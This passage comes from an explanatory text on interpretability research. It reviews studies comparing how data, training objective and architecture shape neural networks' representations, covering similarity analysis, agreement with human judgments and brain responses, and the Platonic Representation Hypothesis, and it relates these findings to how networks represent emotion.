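A more direct test would be to train an LSTM and a transformer on the same text until they reached the same loss, then compare how well each represented emotion in sentences like *not happy, just relieved*, varying the distance between the negation and the emotion word. A consistent difference across several random seeds would be good evidence that architecture affects what a network learns about emotion as well as how quickly it learns to predict text.

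## Studies that compare the ingredients across many models

Training a new network for every combination of data, objective and algorithm is expensive. It is cheaper to look for patterns across networks that other people have already trained. Developers have published hundreds of image networks, and several research teams have compared large numbers of them.

The studies in this section deal with grammar, prediction error on text and photographs of objects, and none of them measured affect. But they compare data, objective and algorithm more directly than most emotion studies do, so they give some idea of what a similar study of emotion might find.

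### Comparing tables of similarities

We can't compare two networks' representations number by number, because the third number in one network has no particular connection with the third number in another. Representational similarity analysis gets around this by comparing how each network relates the inputs to one another. Suppose three networks process photographs of a birthday party, a wedding and a funeral, and give them these representations:

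| | Party | Wedding | Funeral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Network B | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−1, 0) |
| Network C | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |

For each network, we calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of photographs:

| | Party and wedding | Party and funeral | Wedding and funeral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Network B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
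| Network C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

Network B's representations are network A's rotated by 90°, so the two networks have identical similarities, and the correlation between those similarities is 1. We therefore can't use this method to determine which axes a network uses, such as whether it has a separate number for valence.

The correlation between A and C is 0.88, because the party and the funeral are the least similar pair in both networks. But the wedding is closer to the party in A and closer to the funeral in C, perhaps because the wedding and the funeral both show rows of people in formal clothes. Two networks can therefore be highly correlated overall but differ on the comparison that matters most for emotion.

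Three pairs are far too few for a real study, but 118 photographs give 6,903 pairs. One of the two tables can also come from people's judgments or from brain recordings. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain revealed by magnetoencephalography*, for example, used tables for 48 images to compare a network with the human brain. Hollowell applied the same idea to compare emotion similarities in base and tuned Gemma models.

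A weakness of the method is that strongly represented features dominate the table. Suppose a network represents a photograph's color with a number between −10 and 10, and its happiness with a number between −1 and 1. A happy red photograph is (10, 1) and a sad red one is (10, −1), so their similarity is 0.98. The happy red photograph and a happy blue one, (−10, 1), have a similarity of −0.98. The table would mostly reflect color, even though a probe could read happiness perfectly. *Representation Biases* warns that such differences in strength are common in neural networks and could distort comparisons with brains.

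### Agreement with people's judgments

*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared image networks with 1.46 million human judgments. For each judgment, a person saw photographs of three different kinds of object and picked the one least like the other two. A network's choice is the photograph outside its most similar pair, so network A would choose the funeral and network C the party. Guessing would match people's choices 33% of the time. The best possible score is about 67%, because people don't always agree with each other.

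Networks that were better at classifying ImageNet photographs were hardly any better at matching people (r = 0.10). AlexNet, an early network that classifies about 57% of these photographs correctly, matched people 50.5% of the time. One version of ResNet-101 classifies 79% correctly and matched people 50.9% of the time.

The researchers also trained a linear transformation of each network's representations to match people's choices as well as possible, then tested it on other objects. Like a probe, this can bring out information that the raw similarities hide. These are some of the results:

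| What differs | Networks | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 16 networks with the same data and objective | 55.0% to 56.1% |
| Objective | ResNet-50 with squared error | 49.9% |
| | ResNet-50 with cosine softmax | 56.7% |
| Data | Small vision transformer, ImageNet-1K | 48.3% |
| | Small vision transformer, ImageNet-21K | 56.6% |
| Data | Large vision transformer, ImageNet-1K | 51.4% |
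| | Large vision transformer, ImageNet-21K | 51.3% |

The 16 architectures differ by up to 9 percentage points in ImageNet accuracy but by only about one point in agreement with people. The two ResNet-50 networks have almost the same ImageNet accuracy but differ by nearly seven points in agreement. Their objectives, squared error and cosine softmax, are only different formulas for scoring the same classification task, so even a small change of objective can affect agreement with people.

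ImageNet-21K has more images and categories than ImageNet-1K. Training on ImageNet-21K helped the small transformer a lot but made no difference to the large one, so the effect of data can depend on the network.

The networks that agreed best with people had learned from much larger collections. Ten networks trained to match images with text scored between 59.9% and 61.2%. A very large transformer trained on about three billion labeled images also scored 61.2%, so learning from captions isn't necessary for this level of agreement. Results differed little across the image-text collections, which ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, and Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that still larger collections would close the remaining gap. Networks trained on EcoSet agreed with people less than ImageNet networks did, even though EcoSet's developers wanted it to produce more humanlike vision.

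Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that training data and objective strongly affect a network's agreement with people, while architecture and size have essentially no effect. Two smaller sets of judgments, in which people arranged photographs on a screen, showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that architecture and size matter little, at least among the networks tested, but it doesn't show that the whole learning algorithm is unimportant. Two versions of ResNet-152 with the same listed data and objective scored 56.0% and 50.7%, presumably because of other training settings, some of which are part of the learning algorithm.

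The results also varied by kind of object. On vehicles, before the linear transformation, ResNets trained with cosine softmax did best and image-text networks were among the worst. On an animal-related concept, image-text networks did well and ImageNet networks did worst. The ranking for objects in general may therefore not hold for emotions.

### Agreement with brain responses

Comparisons with brain activity suggest that the training objective matters less. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases*, tested how well different networks predict brain activity in people looking at images. *Large scale benchmarking of diverse artificial vision models*, a report on this research, describes 224 networks chosen so that the researchers could vary one property while holding others constant. Networks with very different architectures predicted brain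 activity almost equally well, as did networks trained only on images and networks trained to match images with language.

Many networks predicted brain responses well even though their representations clearly differed, and Conwell and colleagues suggest that the usual way of linking networks to brains may be too flexible. Researchers often fit a regression that gives each of a network's numbers its own weight. If a brain region responded to happiness, the regression could predict its response from our color-dominated network just as well as from one that mostly represented happiness, by giving the small happiness number a large weight. Two networks that predict brain responses about equally well therefore may not have similar representations.

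The effect of the objective may also depend on which objectives researchers compare. In *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models*, a workshop paper on 72 networks and 16 brain regions, Conwell et al. (2021) found that the training task had clear effects, and that networks trained to categorize images and self-supervised networks did relatively well. Architecture again made very little difference.

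Other studies suggest that training and varied data matter more than architecture. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues found in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* that nine architectures could all predict responses in a high-level visual region after training and fitting to the brain data. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* compared networks with the same architecture but different training images. Networks trained on a broad range of images predicted brain responses better than those trained only on faces. A network trained only on faces might still be better at recognizing expressions, which the study's measure wouldn't necessarily show.

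### Similarities on one set of images and another

Two networks that represent animals similarly may still represent faces differently. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, investigated how often this happens. They measured the similarity between every pair of 64 image networks on each of 23 datasets, such as medical images and photographs of flowers. This gave a list of 2,016 similarities for each dataset, and they then correlated the lists from different datasets.

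The average correlation was 0.76, so pairs of networks that are relatively similar on one dataset tend to be relatively similar on another, but with many exceptions. The training objective made the clearest difference. Similarity was most consistent across datasets for pairs of self-supervised networks, which had learned from images without labels or captions, and least consistent when one network had learned from captions and the other from category labels. Transformers and convolutional networks didn't differ significantly, and network size had a smaller effect than the objective.

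One possible explanation is that labels and captions teach networks particular categories, and the resulting features work less well on images that don't fit those categories. Ciernik and colleagues also consider whether the result could come from reading the representations from different kinds of layer in different networks.

Image-text networks had the most similar representations to each other, but self-supervised networks had the most consistent relationships across datasets. Neither result shows which objective produces the most humanlike concepts.

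### Dimensions that recur in 162 networks

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) split each network's table into 50 dimensions instead of comparing whole tables. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight, which might be high for food and near zero for everything else. The researchers matched each dimension with its closest counterpart in each of the other networks, without using any counterpart twice. A dimension's universality is its average match, scaled so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match in every other network.

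They applied this to 162 networks and 22,248 photographs. The most universal dimension scored 0.54, compared with a typical ceiling of about 0.84 from repeated runs on the same network. People could make sense of nearly all the most universal dimensions, and 80% of these grouped photographs by a shared object or idea. People could not identify a pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions.

The researchers then compared groups of networks that differed mainly in one ingredient. In this table, ω² estimates the share of the variation in universality associated with the difference between groups, and g is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. The last column gives p-values corrected for multiple comparisons.

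| What differs | Networks | Effect size | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 | ω² = 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Visual task | 23 | ω² = 0.60 | below 0.001 |
| Contrastive or other self-supervised objective | 10 | g = 1.76 | 0.065 |
| Captions, altered images or both | 9 | ω² = 0.38 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K | 12 | g = −0.18 | above 0.99 |

Size and ImageNet accuracy also had almost no correlation with universality. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single ingredient explains which dimensions recur.

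This conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't mean the ingredients have no effect. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes had clearly more universal dimensions than networks trained on simpler visual tasks, such as removing noise from an image. The comparisons of other objectives also found large effects but included only nine or ten networks each, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

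Seven networks trained on different web-scale collections of captioned images had fairly similar universality. But a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, about half the 0.102 to 0.106 of similar networks trained on varied objects. Training data can look unimportant when all the networks being compared were trained on broad collections, which is the range problem described earlier.

Untrained networks scored close to zero, so these dimensions don't come from architecture alone. Networks with more universal dimensions also matched people's odd-one-out choices better (r = 0.76) and better predicted recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys (r = 0.74). Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, reached a similar conclusion about human brains. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity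 to brain responses.

### Why these results can all be true

The four studies measured agreement with people, prediction of brain responses, consistency across datasets and recurrence of dimensions. A change in training can affect one of these without affecting the others. Suppose we add many photographs of funerals to one network's training data and it develops a dimension for grief. If people use grief when they compare photographs, the network will agree with them more often. But if no other network has learned that dimension, its universality will be low. The network also might not predict brain responses any better, if the regression could already get the same result by combining other features.

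Agreement with people and universality have a correlation of 0.76, which means that they share about 58% of their variance, so training on ImageNet-21K could still improve one without the other. The studies also used different networks and grouped them differently. Muttenthaler and colleagues classify the methods Barlow Twins and SwAV as non-contrastive, whereas Mahner and colleagues count them as contrastive. A finding about "contrastive objectives" can therefore refer to different sets of networks, depending on the study.

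Another problem is that the training objective and the data often change together. In Ciernik and colleagues' collection, only image-text networks were trained on the largest datasets, no image-text network was trained on either version of ImageNet, and every network trained on ImageNet-21K was supervised. A difference between image-text and supervised networks could therefore come from the captions, the number of images or the kind of images.

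The same problem affects a comparison by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, who counted how often exactly one of two networks classified an image correctly. They mostly compared networks with similar overall accuracy. Changing the architecture made the networks' errors diverge more than changing the starting weights did, changing the objective had a larger effect, and changing the dataset had the largest. But only two networks differed mainly in objective, and the networks whose errors diverged most tended to differ in both objective and dataset.

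### Training sentences and recurrent architectures

Researchers who train their own networks can avoid this mixing of ingredients. In *Can RNNs trained on harder subject-verb agreement instances still perform well on easier ones?*, Bansal, Bhatt and Agarwal (2020) trained four recurrent architectures on two sets of 97,842 Wikipedia sentences. One set was a natural sample, in which 93% of sentences were easy. Every sentence in the other set had at least one misleading noun between the subject and the verb, like *cabinet* in *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*. They trained each architecture with two objectives, predicting the next word and judging whether a sentence was grammatical, and repeated everything with five random seeds.

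The researchers built a similarity table for each network from 2,000 sentences and drew a map with similar networks close together. Under both objectives, a straight line could separate the networks trained on natural sentences from those trained on hard ones, whatever their architecture. An architecture designed to favor nested sentence structure wasn't clearly separate from an ordinary LSTM. There were some differences between other architectures, but the choice of sentences mattered more than the architecture.

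The LSTM's accuracy shows how data and objective interacted:

| Training sentences | Objective | No misleading nouns | Three misleading nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Next word | 98% | 78% |
| Natural | Grammar judgment | 97% | 82% |
| Hard only | Next word | 89% | 95% |
| Hard only | Grammar judgment | 60% | 97% |

Training on hard sentences made the LSTM better at hard cases and worse at easy ones. Its performance on easy cases fell much more when it was trained to judge grammar, a task where guessing would be right half the time. So the effect of the data depended on the objective, although the grammar task also added an incorrect version of each sentence to the training data.

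An equivalent for emotion would be to train networks only on sentences like *not happy, just relieved* and then test them on *happy*. They might learn a rule that fits those sentences instead of a general concept of happiness. However, the study's two training sets were extremely different, and all four architectures were recurrent. Architecture might appear to matter more in a study that used more similar training sets and included a transformer.

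### What loss curves show about concepts

A larger comparison of language models used prediction error instead of representations. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, analyzed more than 6,000 checkpoints. For each checkpoint, they compared the loss on general text with the loss on the correct answers to nine tests, mostly of common sense and general knowledge. The relationship usually fitted this formula:

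test loss ≈ K × (text loss − lowest text loss)^κ + lowest test loss

The constants K and κ set the shape of the curve. The lowest losses are estimates of the best loss that models trained on that data could achieve.

As an invented example, let K be 0.8, κ be 1, the lowest text loss be 1.5 and the lowest test loss be 1. A model with a text loss of 3.0 has a test loss of 2.2, and one with a text loss of 2.5 has a test loss of 1.8. If different training data raised K to 1, the test losses would be 2.5 and 2.0. A model trained on that data could predict general text equally well but do worse on the tests.

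The researchers changed one ingredient at a time and checked whether the curve moved. Changing the pretraining text moved it substantially, and even removing duplicate documents moved it slightly. Changing the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, usually made a minor difference. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different architecture, barely moved the curve. Model size and optimizer settings had little or no effect.

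Architecture can still have a sizable effect on performance. In our example, a better architecture might lower the text loss from 3.0 to 2.5 with the same amount of computation, which would also lower the test loss from 2.2 to 1.8. The model would have moved further along the same curve, whereas a change in the data can put it on a different one.

Equal losses don't show that two models have learned the same concepts, even on SocialIQA, the only one of the nine tests that covers social situations. To check whether the concepts differ, researchers could probe Llama and Mamba models that have the same training text and similar losses.

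### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks are converging on a shared representation. Under this hypothesis, as networks grow larger and perform better, their representations become more similar despite differences in architecture, objective and training data. This can include a network trained on images and another trained on text. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances, since images and text can both be evidence about the same world.

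If the hypothesis is true, it may matter less which ingredient contributes most in large networks, because any powerful architecture with a general enough objective and varied data would learn roughly the same concepts. For example, networks trained on novels, films and recorded conversations might learn similar relationships between fear, anger and relief.

Recent research has questioned how similar the networks really are. As Mahner and colleagues describe, a 2026 study by Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that wider and deeper networks can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to shared concepts. We can see one way this could happen with linear CKA, a common measure that also compares networks' similarity tables. The tables include each image's similarity with itself. When two networks give images long lists of random numbers, different images look almost unrelated and each image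 still matches itself, so the two tables look alike. For *n* images and *p* random numbers per image, the expected score is roughly

CKA ≈ p / (p + n)

On 1,000 images, two unrelated random networks would get a similarity score of about 0.09 if each represented an image with 100 numbers, and about 0.8 if each used 4,000. The measure itself could therefore account for part of a rise in similarity with size.

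The results also depend on which images are used to compare the networks. Ciernik and colleagues found that networks with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations on narrow datasets, such as photographs of flowers. On ImageNet, which covers many kinds of object, many pairs of networks did well with quite different representations. Other work that Mahner and colleagues cite suggests that image and text networks converge only when the images and text share enough information. That could make convergence particularly difficult for feelings that people write about but don't show.

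According to Gröger and colleagues, after correcting for the inflated scores, the remaining similarity between networks is mainly in which inputs are nearest neighbors. Networks might all place a photograph of one wedding near photographs of other weddings but differ, as networks A and C did, in whether they place weddings closer to parties or funerals. Similarly, they might all place two frightened people close together but differ in how close they place fear to anger.
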